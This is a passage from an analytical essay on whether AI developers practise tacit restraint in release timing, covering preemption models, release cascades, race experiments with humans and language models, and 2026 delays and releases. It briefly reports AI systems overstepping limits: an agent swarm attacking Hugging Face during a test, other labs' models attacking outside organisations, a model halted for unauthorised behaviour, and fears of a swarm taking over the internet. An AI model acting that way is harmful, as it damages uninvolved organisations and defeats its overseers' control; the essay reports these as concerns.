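Another remedy is to let one member decide for everybody. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, shows that even letting the tallest person decide would remove most of the loss. More practically, it suggests deferring to existing institutions, and gives the example of a group of scientific journals that agreed to screen papers for information that could help someone build a biological weapon. AI developers could defer to a common evaluator in the same way, though that would move them from tacit restraint towards an agreement.

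*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* notes that the philosophers who advise conforming concede that history does not clearly support their advice. The objection is fair, because if developers have overestimated a danger, one that releases anyway may benefit everyone. But the arithmetic still shows that restraint is fragile, whether or not it should last.

A developer can also be wrong about its rivals. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium might sustain an explosive chain reaction, and at first he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was already working on a bomb and confided in colleagues. Bostrom and colleagues credit him with starting Britain's bomb project, and report that he later thought he had overestimated the German threat.

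### Releasing early for fear of being beaten

Rotblat's decision was a case of preemption, which means moving earlier than one would like because a rival may move first. Suppose a model is worth 100 if its developer releases it today, and another week of work would add 3%. If a rival releases first, the model loses half its value. With a 5% chance of being beaten during the week, waiting is worth 103 × 0.975, or 100.4, and with a 6% chance it is worth 99.9. The developer should wait only while the weekly chance is below about 5.8%. If four rivals are equally likely to release, waiting is worthwhile only if each has less than a 1.5% chance of releasing that week.

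The gain from another week usually shrinks as a model improves. Suppose the first week of extra work adds 6% and each later week adds half a percentage point less than the one before. The developer releases the model when the next week's gain no longer outweighs the risk of waiting.

| Weekly chance of being beaten | Weeks the developer waits |
|---|---|
| 0% | 12 |
| 4% | 8 |
| 8% | 4 |
| 12% | 0 |

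These chances depend on what the other developers do. If each starts to fear a 4% weekly risk that another will release first, and so plans to release after 8 weeks instead of 12, each becomes a bigger threat to the rest. The weekly risk might then rise to 8%, which would shorten the wait to 4 weeks. This could continue until everyone releases at once, even though no developer's model or view of the danger has changed.

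Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, show that when two firms can each adopt a new technology, the threat of preemption leaves them with equal profits. If going first were worth more than going second, the firm due to go second would move slightly before its rival, and the rival would then move earlier still. They stop only when the first mover adopts so early that going first is worth no more than going second.

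Their paper also shows that if the gain from preemption is small enough, the two firms can both adopt late, which is the best outcome that treats them alike, and neither has a reason to adopt sooner. Ordinary model releases may meet this condition because their leads are usually short, but a release that promised a lasting lead would not. The equal-profit result doesn't hold in general for more than two firms, so it is a poor guide to how early the first of five developers would move.

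#### What rushing does to quality

The best evidence that fear of being beaten lowers quality comes from structural biology, where scientists work out the shapes of proteins. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) uses data from a public archive that scores each structure by how well it fits the experimental results. Hill and Stein predicted each project's importance from what was known about the protein beforehand. Projects at the 90th percentile of predicted importance were 60% more likely to involve a race between teams than projects at the 10th. Scientists also finished them more than two months faster, and the quality of the structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

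The pattern was weaker among government-funded groups whose task was to map many structures and who cared less about publishing first. Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment in several sciences, in which researchers who believed a project was very competitive said they would work faster and do fewer checks. Together, these results make a good case that much of the drop was caused by competition, rather than by important proteins being harder to solve.

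Later teams recovered most of the lost quality by solving the same structures again, which has cost an estimated $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971. AI developers can also repair a rushed model after release, but an accident in the meantime may harm people who had no part in the race.

Scientists also seem to race harder than the stakes justify. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that a team beaten to publication received 21% fewer citations than the winner. The 822 structural biologists they surveyed expected a loss of 59%. The biologists also put the chance of being beaten between submission and publication at 27%, when it was about 3%. Multiplying the chance by the loss, their estimates give an expected loss of 16% of citations, about 25 times the 0.6% that the actual figures give.

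Nobody has measured whether AI developers make the same mistake. If they do, good public data on how long leads last would slow the race without changing what anyone gains by releasing first. Some journals reduce the gain from coming first by offering a grace period in which they still consider papers from teams that were beaten to publication. Large customers could reduce it for AI developers by refusing to sign long contracts in the weeks after a release.

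### How one release pushes out the next

A cascade begins when one developer's release prompts a second developer to release, which prompts a third. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter described such chains using thresholds, the number of others who must act before a given person joins in. Suppose developer A will release regardless, B will release once one other has, C once two have, D once three have and E once four have. All five then release in turn. If B instead waits until two others have released, only A releases. The group is barely more cautious on average, but four models stay unreleased.

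An outsider therefore learns little from knowing that most developers are cautious. The outcome can depend on whichever developer is next in line.

#### ChatGPT and the models held back before it

The clearest example began in 2022, when at least three companies had capable language models the public could not use. Google presented LaMDA, a model built for conversation, in May 2021, and from August 2022 let a limited number of people try it in a test app. That December, Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told staff that the company had to move more conservatively than a small startup because of the risk to its reputation, CNBC reported. Such models also produce false statements that sound confident, a serious problem for a company that people rely on for search.

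Anthropic had trained its first Claude in the spring of 2022 and was holding it back because, according to Amodei, it feared an arms race. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 that August and was still testing it.

In mid-November 2022, OpenAI's managers told staff to prepare a chatbot based on an older model. The New York Times later reported that some executives feared a rival would release one before GPT-4 was ready. According to The Atlantic, rumours had spread inside OpenAI that Anthropic was building a chatbot. If both reports are right, rumours about a model that Anthropic was holding back to avoid a race helped to start that race. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, and it had a million users within five days.

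| Date | Response | Days after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 21 December 2022 | The New York Times reports that Google's management has declared a "code red" | 21 |
| 6 February 2023 | Google announces Bard, a chatbot based on LaMDA, for selected testers | 68 |
| 7 February 2023 | Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, presents a chatbot in its Bing search engine | 69 |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4, and Anthropic releases Claude | 104 |
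| 21 March 2023 | Google opens Bard to the public in the United States and Britain | 111 |

The responses showed signs of haste. In January, The New York Times reported that a Google presentation proposed to "recalibrate" how much risk the company would accept in releasing AI. Bard's first advertisement contained an error about a space telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Within ten days of launching Bing's chatbot, Microsoft limited it to five exchanges per conversation because longer conversations had produced threats and declarations of love.

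OpenAI knew that its own timing mattered. According to its report on GPT-4, the company asked forecasters how the launch might speed up the race. They predicted that waiting another six months would reduce the acceleration, as would publicising the model more quietly, but OpenAI released it in March.

This was only partly the end of tacit restraint. Google had its own reasons to wait, and nothing suggests that it was relying on OpenAI to do the same. Those reasons still applied in February, when its chatbot remained unreliable, so the pressure to respond must have outweighed them. ChatGPT's release also showed every company that the public would use a chatbot despite its errors, and some might have released for that reason even if they had lost no customers. It is hard to tell from outside whether companies released because of competitive pressure or because of what they had learned about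 the public, and both probably played a part.

#### The code red of December 2025

Response times have since shortened. Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025. On 1 December, Altman declared his own "code red" in a memo to OpenAI's staff, postponing work on advertising and other products in order to improve ChatGPT. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, 23 days after Gemini 3.

In the running example with 14-week cycles, a response after 23 days leaves the first developer with an average of about 8.3 for the cycle, less than the 10 it would have earned by waiting. Google had taken 111 days to open Bard to the public, which is longer than the whole cycle. The comparison shows how fast a company can respond, but it doesn't show how restraint ends, because nobody was clearly holding back in November 2025. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, also said that GPT-5.2 had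 been in development for months and that the code red did not determine its release date.

A developer practising restraint has a nearly finished model too, so 23 days may be a fair guess at how quickly it could respond. Fast responses help deter a first release, but if one happens anyway, they speed up the cascade and leave the other developers less time to find out whether that release was a mistake.

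### What people and language models do in a race

Researchers can rarely test these mechanisms cleanly in real companies. Two experiments are a partial substitute, though both concern unsafe development rather than release timing.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, pairs of people played companies in a technology race. Each round, both players chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize worth £2. Unsafe choices raised the chance that the winner would suffer a setback and lose everything, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The experimenters recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished.

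People in every group often chose unsafe development. After the first round, they did so 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. The data supported neither the experimenters' prediction that people would choose more safely at 90% than at 60%, nor their prediction that people's attitudes to risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, would affect their choices.

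The main findings come from analyses that the experimenters had not planned. The odds that a player chose unsafe development were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had done so in the previous round. The evidence for the effect in the paper's title, that falling behind leads to unsafe play, is weaker. Players who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development if both had just played safe, but this was statistically significant in only one version of the full analysis, and barely. In a simpler version, players who were ahead played unsafe slightly more often. Even the copying effect was weaker, and just short of significance, once the analysis accounted for each pair's general tendency toward unsafe play. The experiment therefore gives moderate support to the idea that unsafe choices cascade as people respond to what a rival did, and weak support to the idea that falling behind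 drives these cascades.

The game's theory explains why a moderate risk may not deter anyone. When players must either always play safe or always play unsafe, both playing safe and both playing unsafe are equilibria if the risk is between the two levels given earlier, 51.5% and 92.1%. The lower level follows from what a player gains by exploiting a safe rival. Two safe players expect 59 points each, while an unsafe player facing a safe one expects 121.6 if there is no setback. The upper level is so high because a player facing an unsafe rival expects only 5.4 points from playing safe, compared with 68 from playing unsafe if there is no setback.

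The equilibria change if players can copy each other's moves. Always playing safe is then not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels tested, because a rival can play unsafe once, play safe from then on, and win by half a step at little risk. At a maximum risk of 90%, the only equilibrium is to start safe and copy the rival's moves. A developer that will always hold back is similarly easy to exploit, unless its rivals also prefer to wait.

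Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) put language models into the same race in *Humans Are More Diverse*. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 17% of the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 33%, and three Gemini models between 73% and 83%. Humans averaged 56%. The sample had 60 player records for each of seven models. The models mostly repeated a few patterns, whereas the human players covered all eleven that the analysis found.

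The same study ran 180 races with three, four or five players, using two OpenAI models. The rate of unsafe play didn't rise or fall steadily as the number of players increased. With three, four and five players, it was 16%, 27% and 22% for GPT-5-nano, and 84%, 87% and 84% for GPT-5.4-nano. The payoffs and the length of the instructions also changed with the number of players, so these results don't isolate the effect of having more rivals.

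These results are weak evidence of how companies would behave. Telling a model to be more or less willing to take risks changed its rate of unsafe play by 51 to 98 percentage points, far more than its position in the race seemed to. Pham and colleagues also tested whether an older, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, could follow the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. A model can evidently produce plausible moves without tracking who is winning.

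### Why restraint is slower to rebuild than to lose

After one developer ends the restraint, it resumes only when all of them wait again. Suppose that after a cascade each of five developers has an independent 80% chance of waiting in each cycle. The chance that all five wait in a given cycle is 33%, so the first cycle without a release comes after about three cycles on average, or 10 months at 14 weeks each. Even then, the developers may not recognise it as restraint, because a developer that waits may have nothing ready to release.

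Trust is also slow to recover. In the earlier reputation example, B's estimate of the probability that A was committed fell to zero after a single release, and no amount of waiting can raise it again. B would need a different kind of evidence, such as new management at A or a binding policy.

The developers also can't fully undo their releases. In practice, they can only resume restraint with the next model. That helps a little, because they don't have to agree on who should withdraw the previous one.

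Retaliation can keep restraint from returning. Suppose both developers copy each other's previous move, and B releases once by mistake. A releases in the next cycle while B waits, then B releases while A waits, and they keep alternating. With a discount factor of 0.9, A's profits from its first retaliation onwards are worth 93.7. If A instead overlooks the mistake and waits, both return to waiting at once, and A's profits are worth 100. A therefore earns more by forgiving the mistake, provided that B does not come to expect forgiveness every time.

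One developer also has to wait first. In the stag hunt with a danger of 7, waiting first was worthwhile against a single rival if the rival had more than about a 4% chance of following. With four rivals and the same payoffs, the developer would have to believe that each had at least a 45% chance of following. That is far below the 94.6% needed when the developer looks only one cycle ahead, but the rivals must be able to see that it is waiting on purpose. An outside evaluator could confirm that it has a finished model, and a restricted release would show directly that the model exists.

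A serious accident could also help. If it convinced developers that a release harms each of them by 10 instead of 7, a developer would need to be only 50% sure that nobody else would release, instead of 80%. With four rivals, the confidence it needs in each would fall from 94.6% to 84%. But the accident would have to persuade all the developers. One that blamed a rival's carelessness and thought its own model safe would have no more reason to wait than before.

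## Applying the analysis to the releases and delays of 2026

AI developers delayed, restricted or suspended leading models at least six times in 2026. From outside, any of these decisions could look like tacit restraint, because a capable model reached fewer people or reached them later than it might have. A delay counts as tacit restraint only if it passes four tests.

### Four tests for restraint

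For a delay to count as tacit restraint, the model must have been finished, including any safeguards its developer thought it needed, because a company can't hold back what it doesn't yet have. Releasing it must have been profitable, since otherwise the developer gave up nothing by waiting. The developer must have been free to release it, which excludes delays that a government imposed. Finally, the decision must have depended on rivals, so that the developer waited because it expected them to wait and would have released its model if they had released theirs.

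Dependence on rivals is the hardest of these to establish. Under tacit restraint, a company would hurry a launch after a rival's launch and wait longer when its rivals waited. Evidence of hurrying alone is not enough, because any competitive company may do that. A developer that delays only because it distrusts its own model would not adjust its timing to its rivals'.

| Case | Finished? | Would release have paid? | Free to release? | Did the choice depend on rivals? |
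|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | Yes | Probably | Apparently | No sign of it |
| Claude Fable 5, June–July | Yes | Yes | No | No sign of it |
| GPT-5.6, June–July | Apparently | Probably | Not fully | No sign of it |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Not to OpenAI's standard | Unclear | Apparently | No sign of it |
| Gemini 4 Argon, September | Yes | Probably | Apparently | Unknown |
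| Anthropic's hold on general releases, November | Models perhaps, safeguards no | Probably | Apparently | Perhaps in part |

Mythos Preview is the clearest case of a company giving up an advantage by delaying a release. Anthropic limited it to selected users in April. Amodei wrote in October that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post otherwise hostile to Anthropic. That four-month delay is longer than the 14-week cycle in the running example. But if Anthropic was several months ahead, its rivals had no comparable model to hold back, so their restraint can't have been its reason for waiting.

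Export controls on Fable 5 and government concerns about GPT-5.6 explain the two summer cases. Neither explanation involves a competitor, although OpenAI may have had more choice than Anthropic because official concerns, unlike export controls, are not binding.

GPT-6.1 Astra fails the test of being finished, at least by OpenAI's account. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the halt under 28 September and attributes it to safety concerns from OpenAI's own researchers. OpenAI said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. The company kept competing, though. By mid-November, Google was comparing its newest model with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol, according to Webtekno's *Google, Claude Opus 5.5 ve GPT-6.2 Sol'a Rakip Olan Yeni Yapay Zekâ*.

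Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and at first restricted access to it. Webtekno reports that Neon replaced Argon in paying users' menu in the Gemini app on 18 November, so Google must have opened Argon to them within seven weeks of the announcement. A company can stage a launch over that period to test safeguards or spread out demand for computing power, and neither purpose has anything to do with rivals.

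That leaves Anthropic's hold in November, which is harder to classify and makes sense only alongside the events that led up to it.

### The autumn in order

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Nine days later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that developers had to improve their models more slowly. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. The other was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

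The essay proposed less than its title might suggest. Anthropic promised to take only one of the three steps alone, letting outside evaluators work inside the company. The other two required coordination between companies and between governments. Amodei described pacing as taking enough time to make models safe and having outsiders confirm it, and wrote that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

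Endorsing the essay therefore committed nobody to holding back a model. Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," and supported independent evaluation, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. Musk and Hassabis also voiced support. None of them named a model they would delay or a condition under which they would delay one.

Reuters then reported that Anthropic was weighing a release to counter Astra. The company launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after the essay and 19 days after Astra. Opus 5.5 must have taken months to build, so Astra can't have prompted its development, but Astra may have affected the launch date. If the Reuters report is right, Anthropic was responding to a rival's release as any competitor would. This broke no promise, but even the essay's author evidently did not take the endorsements as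 a sign that everyone would now wait.

OpenAI did slow down that month, though mainly in training. It paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, then halted GPT-6.1 Astra. Google announced Argon two days after the halt. Google had presumably planned the announcement long before, so the timing is weak evidence about how it would respond to a longer wait by OpenAI. But it does show that OpenAI's delay did not immediately lead Google to delay.

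Anthropic disclosed a delay of its own on 26 October, in the prospectus for its share offering. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic wrote that it had recently decided to postpone pretraining a new model "for more than a month" to protect it better against theft. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, and Anthropic's shares began trading the next day.

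### What Anthropic delayed, and what it did not

On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed legislation and described steps that Anthropic had already taken. Some news reports conflated several of these steps. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, for instance, presents the six weeks as a delay to the release of Anthropic's latest model. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* distinguishes the six-week delay from the pause in general releases. The delay applies to pretraining the next model, which Anthropic moved from November to January, while the pause has no fixed length.

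| Anthropic's measure | What it holds up | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Delay to pretraining | Training of the next model | January, or later if Anthropic is dissatisfied with its progress |
| Pause in general releases | Public access to some new frontier models | When the misuse classifiers are good enough |
| Limit on internal deployment | Full use of one model by Anthropic's staff | After more testing and stronger monitoring |
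| Waiting period | Use of a new model in research to make later models more capable | 14 days after training |

Only the pause in general releases can count as restraint on release timing. If Anthropic starts training a model in January instead of November, the model may reach customers later, but the company is not holding back anything it could sell today.

Anthropic's pause also covers only some of its releases. In the passage that Johnson quotes, Amodei writes that Anthropic pushed back "some model launches", but he doesn't name them. He says that the company's misuse classifiers, which detect and block dangerous requests, were not yet good enough for more capable models. If those classifiers are a necessary part of the product, the held models were unfinished, and the pause resembles the one on GPT-6.1 Astra.

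On its face, Anthropic's pause did not depend on rivals, because the condition Amodei gives is about classifiers. However, Johnson reads the essay as suggesting that Anthropic will not stand by while competitors pass it, and that it hopes to push them towards a larger halt. That agrees with the company's safety policy, under which some of its promises to delay lapse if it no longer has a significant lead. Anthropic might therefore stop waiting if a rival moved far enough ahead, but an ordinary competitor would also pass this half of the test. There is no evidence that Anthropic began the pause because it expected OpenAI or Google to hold back.

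### OpenAI's statement the same day

A few hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own statement. They proposed limits on how much smarter than people AI systems may become, and said developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes these as limits for AI labs to agree on, so the proposal is for explicit standards.

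According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI said that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. It gave the September pause in training and evaluation as its example, and said the pause had a "real competitive cost". A developer practising tacit restraint expects its rivals to hold back too. If OpenAI described its position accurately, it did not expect this.

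OpenAI's statement makes the usual argument that shared standards would keep cautious developers from falling behind less careful competitors, according to Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026). OpenAI also decided to publish its models' progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, although the figures are commercially sensitive. It did not join Anthropic in pausing general releases. Accounts published by 3 December describe no release or delay after the two companies' statements that would show how either responded to the other.

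### Whether Neon was a defection

Google's release of Neon on 18 November does not count as defection, even though at least one rival was holding something back at the time. A developer can defect only from restraint that it has reason to think exists, and Google had no visible group of rivals that were waiting. Anthropic had released two models on 9 November and did not announce its pause until 30 November. OpenAI had publicly shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but because of a fault in the model.

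Google could still have acted against something it had endorsed. Hassabis had supported pacing, and Google had signed the White House accord on internal controls and outside audits, but neither commitment included a rule on release dates. The closest standard is Amodei's definition of pacing, which requires a company to take adequate time over safety and outside evaluators to confirm that it did. Google reports that Neon has protections against severe misuse comparable to those of Carbon, a larger Gemini 4 model. It also reports that its monitor for misaligned behaviour raised fewer alerts for Neon than for Carbon in internal coding work, where Carbon's rate was already low. Google restricts a cyber-defence version of Neon to vetted users. Much of this evidence comes from Google's own tests, so it supports the claim that Google took care but isn't outside confirmation.

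Neon also nearly satisfies the rule "match the frontier but do not advance it". It scored 61 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and ranked third, behind larger and slower models. Webtekno gives Opus 5.5 a score of 59 and GPT-6.2 Sol 57. But Google claims first place for Neon on several other tests, including an index of coding agents, while Opus 5.5 beats it on two other programming tests. A rival could therefore cite some tests to argue that Neon advanced the frontier, and Google could cite others to dispute it.

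Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model* (2026) reports Google's claim that Neon finishes tasks three times as fast as Carbon at roughly 60% of the cost. A cheaper model of the same ability adds little to what the most capable AI can do, but it may take more customers from a rival that is delaying its own release than a slightly better model at a higher price would. A norm that limited only capability would permit such a release, but the rival might still retaliate.

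So Neon was an ordinary competitive release. It would have been a defection only if Google had known of a common practice of waiting and had expected others to keep to it.

### The earlier steps applied to these events

Anthropic and OpenAI both say that waiting cost them money. Each has a motive to exaggerate the loss, but the claim is plausible because spending moved towards OpenAI after Astra and towards Google after Neon. By late November, Anthropic was holding back some models while Google was releasing. In the running example, a developer in that position earns 2 instead of the 6 it would get by releasing too, and a developer following a trigger strategy would release. Anthropic kept waiting, which suggests that it had some other reason to wait. Its real loss was probably much smaller than the example's loss of 4 out of 6, since Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 were already on sale.

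Repeated play can sustain joint waiting only once it has begun, and there was no period of joint waiting in the autumn. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all released leading models in the 76 days between Astra and Neon, which is less than one 14-week cycle. These releases don't show whether the threat of retaliation would sustain restraint, because there was no joint restraint for any developer to lose. The pace does show that each could respond quickly to a rival's release if restraint ever began.

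The politics of regulation could make tacit restraint harder to begin. Amodei wants Congress to let a regulator block the training and deployment of models that lack adequate safeguards. In September, the leader of the House Democrats said that AI regulation would be a top priority if his party won, which it did in November. If a law named a date from which a regulator would control releases, developers would know which release cycle was the last before that date, and this would weaken the case for waiting in the meantime. A law that took effect as soon as it passed would avoid this problem.

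Belief in a shared danger has grown more visible. KTVU lists incidents, all disclosed since July, in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google attacked outside organisations. Amodei argued in September that every leading developer should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. This moves the developers' stated payoffs towards a stag hunt. But these attacks happened during tests, so delaying public release would not have stopped them. Anthropic's limits on internal use address that danger, while its pause in general releases addresses misuse by customers, for which these incidents provide weaker public evidence.

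It is also unclear whether Amodei would rather have everyone wait than release alone. In January he said he would prefer to go slower, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In November he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi asks him whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included all the relevant parties. That question distinguishes a stag hunt from a prisoner's dilemma more clearly than anything Amodei has said so far. But a six-week delay is much milder than an indefinite pause, so he could consistently reject the pause and still prefer that everyone delay.

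Hidden progress remains a problem. Outsiders never saw the original date for Anthropic's pretraining run and can't see when the run starts, as Tech Trenches objects. The prospectus is better evidence than the essay, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk. Embedded evaluators could confirm the delay, although thezvi argues that companies have given them less access than an employee would have. Limiting internal deployment is in principle a stronger signal than delaying a release, because the company gives up part of any lead it could build in private, but rivals have to be able to check that the limit is real.

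OpenAI's perplexity figures could give rivals some limited help. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, according to UA.News. A rival could therefore use the figures to follow OpenAI's progress from one model to the next, but could not safely conclude that OpenAI was ahead. The figures would reveal a hidden lead only if OpenAI published them for unreleased models.

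There are signs of a common rule for models that are unusually good at hacking, though not for leading models in general. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, OpenAI limits access to Astra's full cyber capabilities, and Google offers the cyber version of Neon to vetted defenders. This could be a focal point, or three competitors reaching the same answer to the same danger. We could tell which only if a developer kept its restriction after a rival dropped one.

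The two statements of 30 November agree on little beyond the broader principle that safeguards should come before the next step in capability. Amodei wants a waiting period of about 60 to 90 days, enforced by law, before a significantly stronger model may be used to help build its successors. UA.News points out that OpenAI does not explain what part government should play or what should happen to a company that breaks the rules. Neither statement gives rivals a date or a test for deciding when to hold back a release.

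Concern for its reputation gave Anthropic some reason to pause. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 100 protesters gathered outside the company's offices on the day of its market debut, and that a coalition had just declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Several well-known safety researchers had broken with the company in the preceding months. These critics care about Anthropic's conduct whatever Google does, so their pressure encourages the company to be cautious even if Google is not.

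The releases of Astra, Opus 5.5 and Argon within 27 days do not appear to have been a cascade, in which one release prompts others from developers that would otherwise have waited. There is no sign that these developers would have waited. OpenAI's decision to halt GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September, six days after Opus 5.5 came out, is evidence against a cascade, because a company governed by fear of being beaten would have been more likely to release it.

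### Four readings

**Separate caution** is the simplest explanation of the delays at OpenAI and Anthropic. Each company found a fault in its own model or safeguards and waited to repair it. On this reading, the delays came close together because the summer's incidents alarmed both companies at the same time. OpenAI says it did not know what its rivals would do, and Anthropic acted without waiting for anyone to join it. However, this explanation relies on the companies' own stated reasons. A company that was waiting for its rivals would have a motive to mention only safety, because that explanation carries less antitrust risk.

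**Tacit restraint** has less support, but Amodei describes how it might start. His "Race to the Top" is the idea that a careful company can lead others to copy it. He asks people who accept jobs at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them, and says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. The incentive is competition for staff and customers, and it doesn't depend on a threat to release. Amodei admits that this works best for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

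The method may have worked for embedded evaluators, which OpenAI promised to accept soon after Anthropic did. But a lab gives up far less by admitting evaluators than by withholding a profitable model. In June, Anthropic offered to slow down only if every rival did the same, which Tech Trenches called a pledge Anthropic would never have to keep. In November, Anthropic dropped that condition. Acting first is a sensible way to invite restraint if there is even a small chance that rivals will follow, but it does not amount to restraint between rivals until they do.

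Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have the **protection of incumbents' profits** in mind when they accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, which means shaping an industry's rules to keep competitors out. The theory partly supports them. In the running example, both developers earn 10 if they wait and 6 if they release, so leading companies may gain from a joint slowdown whether or not it makes anyone safer. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Mandatory audits and evaluators would also burden a small company more than a large one. In October, someone leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress, which gave the critics more material for their accusation.

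The companies' behaviour fits this reading poorly, however. Firms protecting their profits would compete less on price as well as on capability, yet Google released a faster and cheaper model in November. Incumbents would also normally want federal rules that override stricter state ones and protect compliant companies from liability for harm. Amodei opposes that protection and wants states to remain free to set stricter rules in most areas. The economist Alex Tabarrok adds, according to UA.News, that regulatory capture usually develops over years and out of sight, whereas the argument over AI is taking place in public before a wary electorate. His point suggests that the companies may not get the rules they want, but they could still want them. The reading is therefore more plausible for their proposals to government than for their delays.

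**Publicity around share offerings** is an explanation supported mainly by timing. Anthropic published the essay eleven days after its shares began trading, and repeated a pretraining delay it had already disclosed in October. Nolan reports that its shares rose about 7% when the market opened that day. Tech Trenches points out that the prospectus had listed the delay as a risk to investors, while the essay presented it as an example of leadership. Meanwhile, Anthropic kept selling new models.

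The share price proves little, because the index provider MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading, which required some funds to buy the stock. An essay published on 30 November also couldn't have raised the price at which Anthropic sold its shares on the 19th. It could still help the company's reputation with its new shareholders, and OpenAI, which has also been preparing an offering, had a similar motive. But publicity can't explain why Mythos was delayed from February to June, since Amodei seems to have discussed that delay only months later. It also doesn't explain why OpenAI would shelve a flagship model and disclose that the model had misbehaved in tests. Publicity is a good explanation for when and how the companies talked about their delays, but not for the delays themselves.

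These readings can be true together. A company may find a real fault, take longer to repair it because no rival is close behind, and then announce the repair at a convenient moment.

### What would tell the readings apart

The most informative event would be a strong general release by OpenAI or Google while Anthropic was still holding models back.

| Observation | Reading it would favour |
|---|---|
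| Anthropic keeps its models back after a rival releases a stronger one | Separate caution |
| Anthropic releases within weeks of the rival, with no sign of better classifiers | A choice that depends on rivals |
| OpenAI and Google hold back finished models that have no reported fault, and release once one of them does | Tacit restraint |
| The leading companies also delay harmless or cheap models, and stop cutting prices | Protection of incumbents' profits |
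| Announcements of caution cluster around share sales, while launches keep to their usual rhythm | Publicity |

Suppose an observer thinks Anthropic's delay is equally likely to reflect separate caution or to depend on what its rivals do. If it depends on rivals, the chance that Anthropic would release within a month of a strong competing launch might be 70%. Under separate caution, the chance might be 20%, because the classifiers could happen to be ready by then. If Anthropic did release within that month, the observer should raise the probability that its choice depends on rivals from 50% to 78%. If it kept waiting, the observer should lower that probability to 27%, so either outcome would be substantial but not conclusive evidence.

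A quick release would still show only that Anthropic responds when a rival moves. Evidence that companies also wait while their rivals wait would require a quiet period in which several had finished models and none released one. Embedded evaluators are the outsiders best placed to confirm that the models were ready. Without them, a quiet winter could mean either that the companies were waiting for one another or that none had a model to release.

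Anthropic's decision in January on whether to begin pretraining will provide earlier but less useful evidence. If Anthropic postpones the run again and explains which security or alignment standard it missed, separate caution becomes a more likely explanation and publicity a less likely one, particularly if the evaluators agree. Starting on time would fit almost every explanation. Either way, the decision is about training, and Anthropic could begin the run while still withholding finished models, or release them all and postpone the run.

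The details of legislation will be better evidence for or against the commercial readings than further essays. A company mainly interested in safety should accept thresholds that bind its own next model and exempt small developers whose systems pose little danger. One that wanted protection from competition would favour expensive duties for newcomers and lenient treatment of models already on sale. If OpenAI's share offering goes ahead, it will similarly help test whether the company's delays were for publicity, since delays made for safety should continue after the sale.
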